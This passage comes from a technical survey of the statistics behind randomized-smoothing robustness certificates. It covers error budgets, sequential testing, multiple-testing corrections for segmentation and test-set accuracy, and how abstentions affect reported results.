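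But Voráček's division is sound if the leading class comes from a separate first round. Let b be the rival with the highest true probability, p_B. The rival with the most observed votes has at least as many votes as b, so its upper bound is at least as high as b's. The bound for b falls below p_B with probability at most α/2, so the same is true of the bound the procedure uses. The other α/2 covers the leading class. In the example above, this gives a radius of about 0.176, slightly more than the bucket method gives.

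Voráček also found that bounding the rival separately raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 from 0.50 with a single bound to 0.61 with two. How α was split between the two bounds had no significant effect.

### Stopping early and adding samples

Most images need far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies. A few hundred are often enough to decide whether g is robust at a fixed radius, so a user might test early and draw more copies only if the result is unclear. However, each test that could issue a certificate adds a chance of issuing a false one. Suppose that the true probability lies exactly at the threshold, so that the claim is false. A test on a first sample certifies it with probability up to 0.001. If the user repeats a failed test on a second, fresh sample, the total probability of a false certificate can rise to almost 0.002. A user who tests at level 0.001 after every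 new copy, and stops only when a test passes, will eventually certify the false claim with probability 1.

Abstaining after looking at the votes cannot produce a false certificate, because an abstention certifies nothing. At worst, it leaves an input uncertified even though g is robust there.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives an adaptive procedure that treats these two kinds of decision separately. The user fixes a radius r and a series of s sample sizes, usually 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. At each stage the procedure draws a fresh sample of the next size and computes a lower bound at level α/s. If the bound is high enough for radius r, the procedure returns the class. Otherwise it computes an upper bound and abstains if that is too low for r. If neither condition is met, it moves to the next stage, or abstains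 if there are no stages left. The upper bounds have a separate error allowance, which limits how often the procedure abstains too early.

The last sample size is 120,000 rather than the usual 100,000 because the Bonferroni correction makes the level of each test stricter, which lowers the largest radius that unanimous votes can certify. For α = 0.001 and four stages, it takes about 20% more copies to restore the maximum radius that CERTIFY reaches with 100,000.

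On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the four-stage procedure used roughly 4,900 samples per image, about one twentieth of what CERTIFY needs. It certified 60% of the images correctly, as did the versions with two or three stages. It settled 75% of the images with the first 100 copies. Only 3% reached the last stage, but they account for about four fifths of all the samples. The saving was 34-fold with a network trained to give more consistent answers under noise, and 55-fold with ten networks that vote together, when the procedure also skipped the last five networks on any copy where the first five agreed.

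At r = 0.75 the saving was only five- to sixfold. Certifying this radius with σ = 0.25 requires a lower bound of 0.99865. At a quarter of α, reaching that bound takes a sample of at least about 6,140, even if every vote agrees. The first two stages use smaller samples, so they can only reject.

Voráček objects that an even split of α over the stages is wasteful when samples are small, and that the procedure must abstain on any input that needs more copies than the last stage allows. Voráček's alternative is a confidence sequence, which gives a bound after every sample, whereas an ordinary confidence bound controls the error only at one sample size chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − α, all the bounds in the sequence are true at once, so the user can stop sampling at any time and for any reason, including that the votes look good.

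A simple way to build one is to recompute the bound only when the sample size doubles, and to spend

α/(k(k + 1))

of the permitted error at sample size 2^k. That is α/2 at 2 samples, α/6 at 4 and α/12 at 8. At 1,024 samples it is α/110, and at 131,072 it is α/306. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel when added up, and the total over infinitely many looks is exactly α. The supply never runs out, however long the user continues.

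The doubling keeps the price low. Between two looks the last bound still applies, and it rests on at least half of the samples drawn so far, so it is not much wider than a new one would be. A sequence that updated its bound after every sample would have to spread α over t looks by time t, whereas doubling needs only about log₂ t. The width of the interval after t samples is then of the order

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t),

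and Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can shrink faster than this by more than a constant factor. The experiments used a finer schedule, in which the sample grows by 10% between looks and look k spends 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). These terms also add up to α.

Voráček's other construction avoids dividing α. A gambler starts with one coin and bets on whether f will return ĉ on the next noisy copy, at odds that would be fair if the true probability were q. In a fair game, a gambler who never goes into debt has a probability of at most α of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α. This bound, Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, however long it lasts. If the gambler's fortune reaches 1,000 coins, we can rule out q with α = 0.001. The bets depend only on earlier votes, not on q, so the same series of bets can test every candidate value of q.

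The table gives the average number of noisy copies per image needed to decide whether g is robust at a fixed radius, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.

| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Doubling-type sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The betting sequence uses 40% to 73% fewer samples than the procedure of Horváth and colleagues. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the experiment, the reduction was only 17% to 47%, so the exact figures depend on the network. The average number of samples is far below 100,000 in every case. An individual image can still require very many samples if its true probability is close to the threshold, so in practice the user has to set a limit and abstain when it is reached.

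### One test for every pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to each pixel of an image. The street scenes in the Cityscapes collection measure 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so each image requires about 2.1 million classifications. If the procedure tested each pixel at level 0.001 and every pixel were a borderline case, it would issue about 2,100 false certificates per image on average.

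*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solves this together with a second problem, which is that one unstable pixel can spoil the result for the whole image. Treating each complete labelling of the image as a single class would take only one run of CERTIFY and need no correction, but hardly any labelling would win a majority, because a change in one pixel's class changes the labelling. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius would let the least stable pixel determine the result for the whole image.

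Their procedure, SegCertify, lets the model abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least 1/2. The ideal smoothed model labels a pixel only if its top-class probability exceeds τ, and the theorem on the radius then guarantees all labelled pixels at the common radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). To estimate this model, SegCertify takes the following steps:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of the image and guess the top class of every pixel.
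2. Run f on n fresh copies and count the votes for each guess.
3. Compute a p-value for each pixel, for the claim that its guessed class has a probability above τ.
4. Apply the Holm or Bonferroni correction to all the p-values, and abstain on every pixel that does not pass.

With probability at least 1 − α, every pixel that SegCertify labels has the class that the ideal model gives it, and keeps that class under any perturbation of the image shorter than the common radius. All pixels share the same noisy copies, so their tests are strongly dependent, but both corrections remain valid in that case. The guarantee covers one image at a time, so a guarantee for a whole collection of images would again have to account for multiple tests.

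The correction noticeably raises the number of votes required when n is small. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a single test at level 0.001 requires 89 of the 100 votes. With 2.1 million pixels, Bonferroni lowers the level to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each pixel's test requires 98 votes. Holm's correction reduces this to 97 once about 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 or more.

A higher threshold needs more copies. For τ = 0.95, a unanimous pixel needs 135 copies to pass a single test, but 419 to pass as one of 2.1 million tests. Fischer and colleagues used 500. When they kept n at 300 and raised τ, accuracy fell slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, because beyond about 0.93 not even a unanimous pixel can pass.

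Holm and Bonferroni gave similar results. On 100 Cityscapes images, Bonferroni usually left at most 0.3 percentage points more pixels unlabeled than Holm. The exception was a model that combines predictions at several image sizes, for which Bonferroni left 1.7 points more pixels unlabeled and reduced accuracy by about 1.3 points. On Pascal Context, a collection of everyday photographs, the two methods did not differ measurably. Fischer and colleagues explain that most pixels have probabilities far from τ, so a slightly different significance level rarely changes the outcome. They still recommend Holm because it adds only about 0.1 seconds to a procedure that takes over a minute per image.

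The noise and the threshold affect the number of unlabelled pixels much more. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, which give a radius of 0.17, the best Cityscapes result was 88% accuracy with abstentions on 6% of pixels. The same base model without certification reached 89%. The abstentions cluster along the borders between objects, where f's prediction varies between classes. When the network ran on images scaled to a quarter of their width and height, raising τ to 0.95 increased the radius to 0.41 and abstentions from 7% to 11%. At full size, doubling σ to 0.5 raised abstentions from 11% to 40% and reduced accuracy from 88% to 34%.

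When SegCertify leaves a pixel unlabelled, the ideal model may abstain there too, or SegCertify may have guessed the wrong class or had too few votes to pass the corrected test. The guarantee doesn't limit how many pixels go unlabelled for the last two reasons, and a procedure that labelled nothing would satisfy it.

Users who can tolerate a few errors may use a generalized correction, which limits the probability of k or more false positives among the labelled pixels to α. In a simulation with a million outputs, allowing even one error greatly increased the number of outputs that passed. However, the guarantee then no longer covers every labelled pixel, and users can't tell which labels might be false.

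The number of tests can also depend on what the model predicts. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) certify models that predict several possible futures, such as a car turning in front of oncoming traffic or waiting for it to pass. Their method sorts the predictions into M clusters and needs three Clopper–Pearson bounds for each, two on the probability of the cluster and one on that of a smaller region inside it. Each bound gets 1/(3M) of the permitted failure probability, which is one sixth for two clusters, as in the car example. As in CERTIFY, the bounds use fresh samples.

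### Certificates that rely on other certificates

In the cases so far, one procedure divides its α among its own tests. The same arithmetic applies when one certificate is valid only if another is true. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses two such certificates to adapt the noise level to the input, since larger radii call for more noise. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a second then labels the image with noise of that level.

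The usual theorem assumes the same σ at the original and the perturbed input. If an attacker could make the first classifier pick a different σ, a certificate for the second would no longer apply. The method therefore runs CERTIFY on both classifiers. The first certificate guarantees that the choice of σ stays the same within a radius R_σ, and is wrong with probability at most β. The second guarantees that the class stays the same within a radius R_c at the chosen σ, and is wrong with probability at most α. By the union bound, both are correct with probability at least 1 − α − β, and the final answer is then stable within the smaller of the two radii. This bound holds even if the noise samples behind the two certificates aren't independent.

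To keep the total failure probability at 0.001, Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each certificate. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1 and an estimated top-class probability of 0.99, this reduces the classification radius from 2.2900 to 2.2877. With an estimate of 0.6, the radius falls from 0.2409 to 0.2401. The reduction is larger when R_σ is smaller than R_c, because the final radius can't exceed either one. The method also takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

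## False certificates among many certified inputs

Researchers usually run CERTIFY on a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues ran it on 500 ImageNet images and on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the full α = 0.001 for every image. Each run can produce a false certificate, so researchers should expect more false certificates as they certify more images.

### The expected number of false certificates

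Choose N inputs before drawing any noise, and run CERTIFY once on each. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the run on input i returns a false certificate, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of Fᵢ is the probability of a false certificate at that input, which is at most α. Expected values add up even if the variables depend on one another, so

E[F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N] ≤ αN.

With α = 0.001, the limit is 0.5 false certificates for 500 inputs and 10 for 10,000.

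The actual number of false certificates is probably much lower if the radius r is fixed in advance. An input at which g is robust at r can't produce a false claim, so only the remaining inputs count toward N. Most of those probably lie far enough below the threshold that their error probability is negligible.

The chance of at least one false certificate grows much faster than most readers of "99.9% confidence" would guess. By the union bound it is at most αN, or 50% for 500 inputs. For 10,000 inputs αN exceeds 1, so the union bound gives no limit at all. If every run failed with probability exactly α, independently of the others, the chance would be

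1 − (1 − α)^N,

which is 39% for 500 inputs and 99.995% for 10,000. Independent runs with smaller error probabilities would give a smaller chance, but the error probabilities are unknown. Someone who certifies the full CIFAR-10 test set in the usual way therefore can't claim with 99.9% confidence, or with any useful confidence, that all the certificates are true.

A few false certificates may have little effect on a reported accuracy, however. In the worst case with 10,000 independent runs, more than 21 certificates would be false in fewer than one in a thousand evaluations, and 21 images are about 0.2% of the test set.

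### A lower bound on certified test-set accuracy

The certified test-set accuracy at radius r is the share of a fixed test set on which g gives the correct class and is robust at r. Since g can only be estimated, papers usually report the approximate certified accuracy, the share of the test set on which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a radius of at least r. Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the true certified accuracy based on the approximate one.

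Let Y be the number of test inputs that count towards the approximate certified accuracy, and H the number on which g really is correct and robust at r. The other B = N − H inputs should not count, but a false certificate can make them count. Let F be the number that do. The remaining Y − F counted inputs are all among the H, so H ≥ Y − F, and an upper bound on F gives a lower bound on H.

Each of the B inputs counts with probability at most α. F therefore has a mean of at most αB and, if the runs are independent, a variance of at most α(1 − α)B. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables is likely to exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, where ρ is a number the user chooses, it gives

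F ≤ αB + √(2α(1 − α)B log(1/ρ)) + log(1/ρ)/3.

B is unknown. In the first term we replace it with N − H, and under the square root with N, which can only make the limit larger. Substituting the result into H ≥ Y − F, collecting the terms in H and dividing by N gives the theorem:

H/N ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · [Y/N − α − √(2α(1 − α) log(1/ρ)/N) − log(1/ρ)/(3N)].

At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images. With α = ρ = 0.001, the three subtracted terms are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points. Dividing by 0.999 adds back about 0.05 points, so the lower bound is 48.0%. This means at least 240 of the 245 images counted were counted correctly. On 10,000 images, the same terms are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02 points, and the total loss is about 0.2 points.

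Most of the loss on 500 images comes from Bernstein's inequality, which is loose when the expected count is below one. Replacing it with the exact binomial distribution raises the lower bound from 240 images to 242, or 48.4%.

Cohen and colleagues plotted corrected and approximate certified accuracy for the same kind of classifier, with σ = 0.25. The two curves almost overlapped, so they left the correction out of their main results. The correction subtracts about one point at every radius. Omitting it is reasonable at an accuracy of 49%, but the correction reduces their 12% at radius 3 to 10.9%, and an approximate certified accuracy of 1% on 500 images would have no positive lower bound.

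The bound holds at each radius separately. For the bounds at seven radii to hold together with probability 99.9%, each should use ρ/7 instead of ρ. This reduces the 48.0% to 47.8%.

In the proof, the test set is fixed and only the noise is random, so the 500 images need not be a random sample. The theorem applies only to them, and ρ does not include the uncertainty from having sampled only 500 images.

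### Inputs that share noise samples

The proof needs independent noise for each input because it uses Bernstein's inequality. Voráček and Hein reuse one set of noise for every image and remark that the literature doesn't require failures on different images to be independent. That is true of the approximate certified accuracy, which involves no claim about the total number of errors, but Theorem 6 does require independence.

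A test set of 10,000 images could consist of ten borderline images, each repeated 1,000 times. Each of the ten has a failure probability of 0.001, and they fail independently. With shared noise, all 1,000 copies of an image fail together or not at all. The expected number of false certificates is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that at least 1,000 certificates, a tenth of the test set, are false. If every copy had fresh noise, the number would be at most 24 with probability at least 99.9%, by Bernstein's inequality.

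In this example, sharing noise lowers the chance of at least one false certificate from 99.995% to 1%, but when errors occur, many occur together. Real test images differ far more than these copies do, so their errors are probably weakly dependent, but no theorem establishes that.

The limit αN on the expected number of false certificates holds however many noise samples the inputs share, and so does the union bound. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) relies on the same fact to certify an altered version of a network, such as a compressed one, without starting again. It takes a lower bound on p_A for the original network and subtracts an upper bound on the probability that the two networks disagree on a noisy copy of the input. The result is a lower bound on p_A for the altered network. Both bounds can use the same noise samples, which makes estimating the disagreement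 twice as fast as with fresh noise.

A weaker version of Theorem 6 also holds however the errors depend on one another. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a count reaches k is at most its expected value divided by k, so F < αB/ρ with probability at least 1 − ρ. With α = ρ = 0.001, the bound is B, which is useless. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the bound to 0.1% of B, so false certificates reduce accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The stricter α also lowers the radius for a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, so a few images may drop below r.

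### The radius cost of a joint guarantee

Sometimes a conclusion depends on every certificate being true. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of outputs that an attacker can change with one perturbed input, for example the number of relabelled pixels. The bound is calculated from the certificates for the individual outputs, so a single false certificate can invalidate it. The paper therefore uses the Bonferroni or Holm correction to limit the probability that any of them is false.

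*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of the sampling at deployment with a check that takes little compute, after tuning the check on n calibration inputs. One version of the tuning computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound for every calibration input. The tuned setting depends on all of these bounds, so each is allowed only 1/n of the permitted failure probability.

For 10,000 test inputs, a Bonferroni correction lowers the failure probability of each run from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same class, the certified radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. The probability that all 10,000 certificates are true, including the radii CERTIFY returned, is then at least 99.9%.

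A deployed system may not know how many inputs it will receive. It can run the i-th input at level

α/(i(i + 1)),

the series that Voráček uses for repeated looks at a single input. These levels add up to α over an endless stream. For unanimous votes the radius is 3.79σ at the first input, 3.60σ at the hundredth, 3.48σ at the ten-thousandth and 3.39σ at the millionth. The hundredth input already gets about the same radius as under Bonferroni for 10,000 inputs, because its level is α divided by 10,100. After that the decline is very slow, and the billionth input would still get 3.30σ.

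Each level must depend only on information available before the input's noise is drawn, such as the input's place in the stream. A system that certifies 10,000 inputs a day could also start a new allowance each day and use α/10,000 for each input. The joint guarantee would then cover only one day at a time, and the chance of at least one false certificate over 1,000 independent days could reach 63%.

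The results differ for less decisive votes. The table compares a single test at level 0.001 with a Bonferroni-corrected test at 10⁻⁷, both with 100,000 noisy copies. The last column gives the number of copies needed to restore the original radius at the stricter level, if the share of votes stays the same.

| Votes for the class | Radius at 0.001 | Radius at 10⁻⁷ | Part of the radius lost | Copies needed |
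|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.60σ | 5.6% | 233,000 |
| 99,000 | 2.29σ | 2.27σ | 1.1% | 281,000 |
| 90,000 | 1.265σ | 1.254σ | 0.9% | 282,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.241σ | 0.232σ | 3.5% | 283,000 |
| 51,000 | 0.0128σ | 0.0044σ | 65% | 283,000 |

The unanimous vote loses the most radius in absolute terms. Its lower bound falls only from about 0.99993 to 0.99984, but Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. At 60,000 votes the lower bound falls by about 0.003, 35 times as much, but the radius shrinks by less than 0.01σ.

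Split votes require a larger increase in sample size, however. For a unanimous vote, the sample size must grow in proportion to log(1/α), which is 2.3 times as large at 10⁻⁷ as at 0.001. For a split vote, the correction moves the bound from 3.09 to 5.20 standard errors below the observed frequency. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the same margin requires a sample (5.20/3.09)², or about 2.8, times as large.

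An input whose vote count is close to a threshold can also lose its certificate altogether. At level 0.001, CERTIFY needs 50,490 votes to return any radius, and at 10⁻⁷ it needs about 50,820. An input with 50,600 votes therefore gets a very small radius without the correction and an abstention with it. Similarly, certifying a radius fixed in advance, such as r = σ, takes about 84,490 votes at level 0.001 and about 84,730 after the correction, so an input with 84,600 votes no longer counts as robust at r. The loss in certified accuracy depends on how many inputs fall between the two thresholds.

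Holm's correction improves little on Bonferroni's. If about half of the 10,000 inputs pass, the significance level for the rest rises to roughly twice the Bonferroni level, which lowers the number of votes needed to certify a radius of r = σ by only about 15 out of 100,000.

### The share of false certificates among those issued

The relevant number for someone who receives only the certificates is the share of them that are false. This share can exceed α, because α limits false certificates as a share of all the inputs tested, including those for which CERTIFY returned no certificate.

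Suppose only 100 of 10,000 inputs are robust at the chosen radius r, and CERTIFY certifies 90 of them. Each of the 9,900 non-robust inputs can get a false certificate with probability up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is up to 9.9. At that limit, CERTIFY issues about 100 certificates and about 10% of them are false, even though no run had a failure probability above 0.1%.

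Let C be the number of certificates issued at radius r, and B the number of inputs for which a certificate at that radius would be false. The expected number of false certificates is at most αB, or about αB/C of those issued. This bound on the share exceeds α whenever B is larger than C. With α = 0.001 and 49% certified accuracy, the bound is still about 0.1% if B is close to 51% of the inputs. For the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 3 on 12% of images, it is about 0.7%.

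A share of 10% would require nearly all of the 9,900 non-robust inputs to lie just below the threshold, which is very unlikely for ordinary photographs. Someone who deliberately selects borderline inputs could come closer. The example mainly shows that the usual guarantee does not rule out a high share of false certificates when certificates are rare.

The check in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* has the same property, with larger numbers. Its guarantee limits the average share of inputs that the check approves even though an attacker has changed their class. This is again a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. In an ImageNet experiment with a limit of 5%, the check approved 56% of the images, so about 9% of the approvals could be false without violating the guarantee.

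The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among all positives, counted as zero when there are none. Controlling it limits the expected share of issued certificates that are false, which α alone does not limit. This control is common in genomics, where researchers test thousands of genes and can tolerate a few false findings if most are real. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* warns that robustness certification, like such fields, risks false findings from improper multiple testing.

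The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Choose a radius r in advance and a target t for the false discovery rate, and compute a p-value for each of the N inputs, for the claim that its guessed class has a high enough probability for radius r. Then:

1. Sort the p-values in increasing order.
2. Find the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most t · j/N.
3. Certify the inputs with the j smallest p-values, and no others.

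If the procedure certifies j inputs, each has passed a test at level tj/N. At most N inputs could pass such a test falsely, so we would expect at most N · tj/N = tj false certificates, a share t of the j issued. This argument is only heuristic, because j itself depends on the p-values, but Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the bound holds when the tests are independent.

With t = 1% and 90 decisive certificates among 10,000 inputs, the level is about 0.00009. The expected number of false certificates from the 9,900 non-robust inputs is then at most about 0.9, instead of 9.9. A unanimous vote at that level can certify a radius of 3.74σ, compared with 3.60σ under Bonferroni. If about half of the inputs pass, the level rises to about 0.005, less strict than the usual 0.001.

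Unlike Holm's procedure, this one doesn't stop at the first p-value that fails. With a target of 0.05 and p-values of 0.0126, 0.013, 0.02 and 0.04, Holm's procedure accepts nothing, but this one accepts all four because the fourth, 0.04, is below its level of 0.05. Its guarantee is weaker, since it limits the share of false certificates only on average over the noise, and any particular certificate may be false.

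If inputs share noise samples, their tests may be dependent. The usual proof covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, one can divide t by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 inputs.

*A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014) deals with p-values that can only be approximated by simulation. In that setting, the usual multiple-testing guarantees hold only up to an additional error probability. Smoothing avoids this further error because the noisy copies are themselves the data, and the binomial formula gives the exact p-value for a vote count.

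Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, show that an adversary can also seriously break the procedure's control of the false discovery rate by altering a few test scores, sometimes only one. In smoothing, changing the scores directly would mean tampering with the votes, because an input altered before the noise is drawn still has a valid p-value.

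Even without tampering, easy inputs make the test more lenient for all the others, because the limit applies to the whole batch. If 9,900 of 10,000 inputs are certain to pass and t = 1%, the level is about 0.01 for the remaining 100 as well. Each of those may have a probability of about 0.01 of getting a false certificate, ten times the usual 0.001, while the false share in the whole batch stays around 0.01%. A user who cares about a particular group should therefore apply the procedure to that group separately.

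### Choosing the best of several noise levels or models

Researchers often certify the same test set with several noise levels and report the best result at each radius. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the best classifier had σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5, with 49%, σ = 0.5 at radius 1, with 37%, and σ = 1 at radii 2 and 3, with 19% and 12%. (Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2. This must be a misprint, since their detailed table gives 0% for that combination.)

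No single classifier achieves all four numbers. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples can't certify any radius above 0.95. With σ = 1, accuracy is 38% rather than 49% at radius 0.5, and 44% rather than 67% without any perturbation. The best results show what smoothing can achieve if the user knows the relevant radius in advance.

Selecting the best of several classifiers can also weaken the statistical guarantee. If Theorem 6 gives a lower bound for each of K classifiers, each failing with probability at most ρ, the bound for the one with the best result may fail with probability up to Kρ. Using ρ/K for each restores the original confidence. This lowers the bounds only slightly, because they depend on ρ only through its logarithm. With a result of 49% on 500 images, the lower bound falls from 48.0% to 47.8% with three classifiers and to 47.5% with a hundred. The classifiers may share noise samples,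 as long as each classifier's noise is independent across images.

If 20 classifiers were not robust on any of 500 test images, and each had the highest error probability that α allows, each would get 0.5 false certificates on average without a correction. The best of the 20 would usually have two or three, for a reported accuracy of about 0.5% instead of zero. Luck in the noise alone therefore can't explain an advantage of several percentage points. Selecting the best classifier can exaggerate its accuracy on new images much more, but that error comes from the choice of test images, which α and ρ do not cover.

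Choosing a classifier separately for each input is riskier. If someone certifies every input at three noise levels, each with α = 0.001, and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate at one input can approach 0.003. The upper bound on the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 inputs then rises from 10 to 30. Running each level at α/3 solves this part of the problem.

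But even a true certificate of this kind covers only the classifier with the selected σ. A deployed system that selects σ separately for each input also needs a certificate for that selection, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.

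## How abstentions enter reported results

CERTIFY abstains when its lower bound on the top-class probability is at most one half. PREDICT, which takes less computation and returns a class without a radius, abstains when the votes don't clearly separate the two leading classes. The same votes can therefore lead one procedure to abstain and the other to return a class. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of an input give 480 votes to one class, 200 to a second, 170 to a third and 150 to a fourth. CERTIFY abstains because no class has a majority. PREDICT returns the leading class because a lead of 480 to 200 leaves almost no doubt about which class f returns most often under noise.

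The failure probability α does not limit either kind of abstention. A procedure can therefore satisfy its guarantee and still abstain on most inputs. Its reported accuracy then depends heavily on how the researchers count those inputs.

### PREDICT and its guarantee

PREDICT takes an input x, a base classifier f, a noise level σ, a sample size n and a failure probability α. It has four steps:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the votes.
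2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the p-value 2 · P[Bin(n_A + n_B, 1/2) ≥ n_A]. This is the probability that a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least this uneven in either direction.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x).

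PREDICT returns a wrong class only if that class leads the count and passes the test. The probability of this is the probability that a wrong class leads, multiplied by the probability that the test passes given that a wrong class leads. A theorem by Hung and Fithian bounds the second factor by α, so the product is also at most α. With two classes, the bound is α/2, because the wrong class has a true probability below one half and passes only with a count that a fair coin would reach with probability at most α/2.

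PREDICT picks the leading class and tests it on the same votes. Doing this in CERTIFY would invalidate its bound. In PREDICT, the factor of 2 in the p-value corrects for the reuse, because either of two tied classes could have led by chance.

Proposition 1 does not limit how often PREDICT abstains, though it is easy to misread that way. If f returns two classes equally often and no others, PREDICT abstains with probability at least 1 − α. Fischer and colleagues mistakenly say in their summary of the method that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α.

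### The ImageNet results from 2019

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and three sample sizes:

| Noisy copies per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

(A sentence in their appendix gives 4% abstentions for 10,000 copies. Their table and main text both give 1%, and 4% is the figure for 1,000 copies, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

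A prediction is "correct" if it matches the true class and "accurate" if it matches g(x). A correct prediction can be inaccurate, because PREDICT may return the true class by chance at an input where g is wrong. Proposition 1 bounds the probability of any inaccurate prediction, including these. The share of inaccurate predictions rounded to zero at all three sample sizes, so nearly all the wrong answers in the table are errors in g, which more noisy copies can't remove.

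Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 lowered the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, raising correct answers by 4 points and wrong answers by 7. Because g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained, Cohen and colleagues concluded that using only 100 copies would reduce accuracy only slightly. Using 100 copies also reduced the time per image from 15 seconds to 0.15.

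### Sample size, failure probability and unstable classifiers

The table below gives the number of votes that PREDICT requires when f returns only two classes.

| Noisy copies | Votes needed at α = 0.001 | Votes needed at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 578 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 5,246 |

If f returns one class with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4 on noisy copies of an input, PREDICT abstains on about 91% of runs with 100 copies and α = 0.001. With 1,000 copies, it abstains on about 0.1%. Lowering α to one in a million gives a stricter guarantee against returning the wrong class, but it raises that 0.1% to about 7%, because the leading class then needs 25 more votes. Drawing more noisy copies can offset this increase.

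Using more noisy copies can add a lot of time on slow hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that standard smoothing with 100,000 copies took 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, even with a compact network. At that speed, 1,000 copies would take about 7 seconds.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured abstentions on a two-class task, flagging high-risk patients from health insurance records, with α = 0.01. With 1,000 copies per record, the abstention rate rose from 0.09% at σ = 0.1 to 8.12% at σ = 1. With 5,000 copies, it rose from 0.03% to 3.63%. At σ = 1, the larger sample lowered the abstention rate by about 4.5 points and raised accuracy by about 2.3 points, from 81.95% to 84.21%. If the reported accuracy counts abstentions as errors, g was right on about half of the records it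 no longer abstained on. Accuracy that low, equal to random guessing, is plausible for records close to the boundary between the two classes.

Abstention rates are much higher when f is unstable under noise. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify text descriptions of network connections as normal or as a type of attack. The method adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. Each noisy copy requires running a model with 8 billion parameters, so Li used only 200 copies, with α = 0.001. A class needs 123 of the 200 votes, or 61.5%, to avoid an abstention, compared with about 50.5% when n is 100,000.

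With σ = 0.25, the abstention rates ranged from 0% to 78% across three datasets and two models:

| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B, noise on attacker's features | LLaMA3-8B, noise on all features | Qwen3-8B, noise on attacker's features | Qwen3-8B, noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 8% | 68% | 14% | 44% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 3% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 78% | 76% | 60% | 27% |

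The models were trained with noise only on the features that an attacker controls, which explains much of the difference between the two kinds of noise. On RT-IoT2022 the models were unstable even under the noise they had trained on. When Li doubled the number of noisy training examples for that dataset, the share of connections certified correctly at a radius of 0.05 rose from 4% to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and from 10% to 69% for Qwen3-8B. Taking more votes could not have done this for inputs on which f returns no class clearly more often than the others.

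Procedures that choose the class in a separate first round can also abstain because that round picked the wrong class. Fischer and colleagues simulated an image with 100 parts, one of them five times as error-prone as the rest. With 100 copies in each round, SegCertify left more parts unlabelled as the error rate rose, mainly because the first round picked wrong classes. With 1,000 copies in each round, it labelled nearly all the parts it should have.

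Systems that chain several predictions have more opportunities to abstain. For a prediction without a radius, Sun and colleagues' method runs PREDICT twice, once for the noise level and once for the class, each at α/2. It gives a complete answer only if neither run abstains.

### Counting conventions

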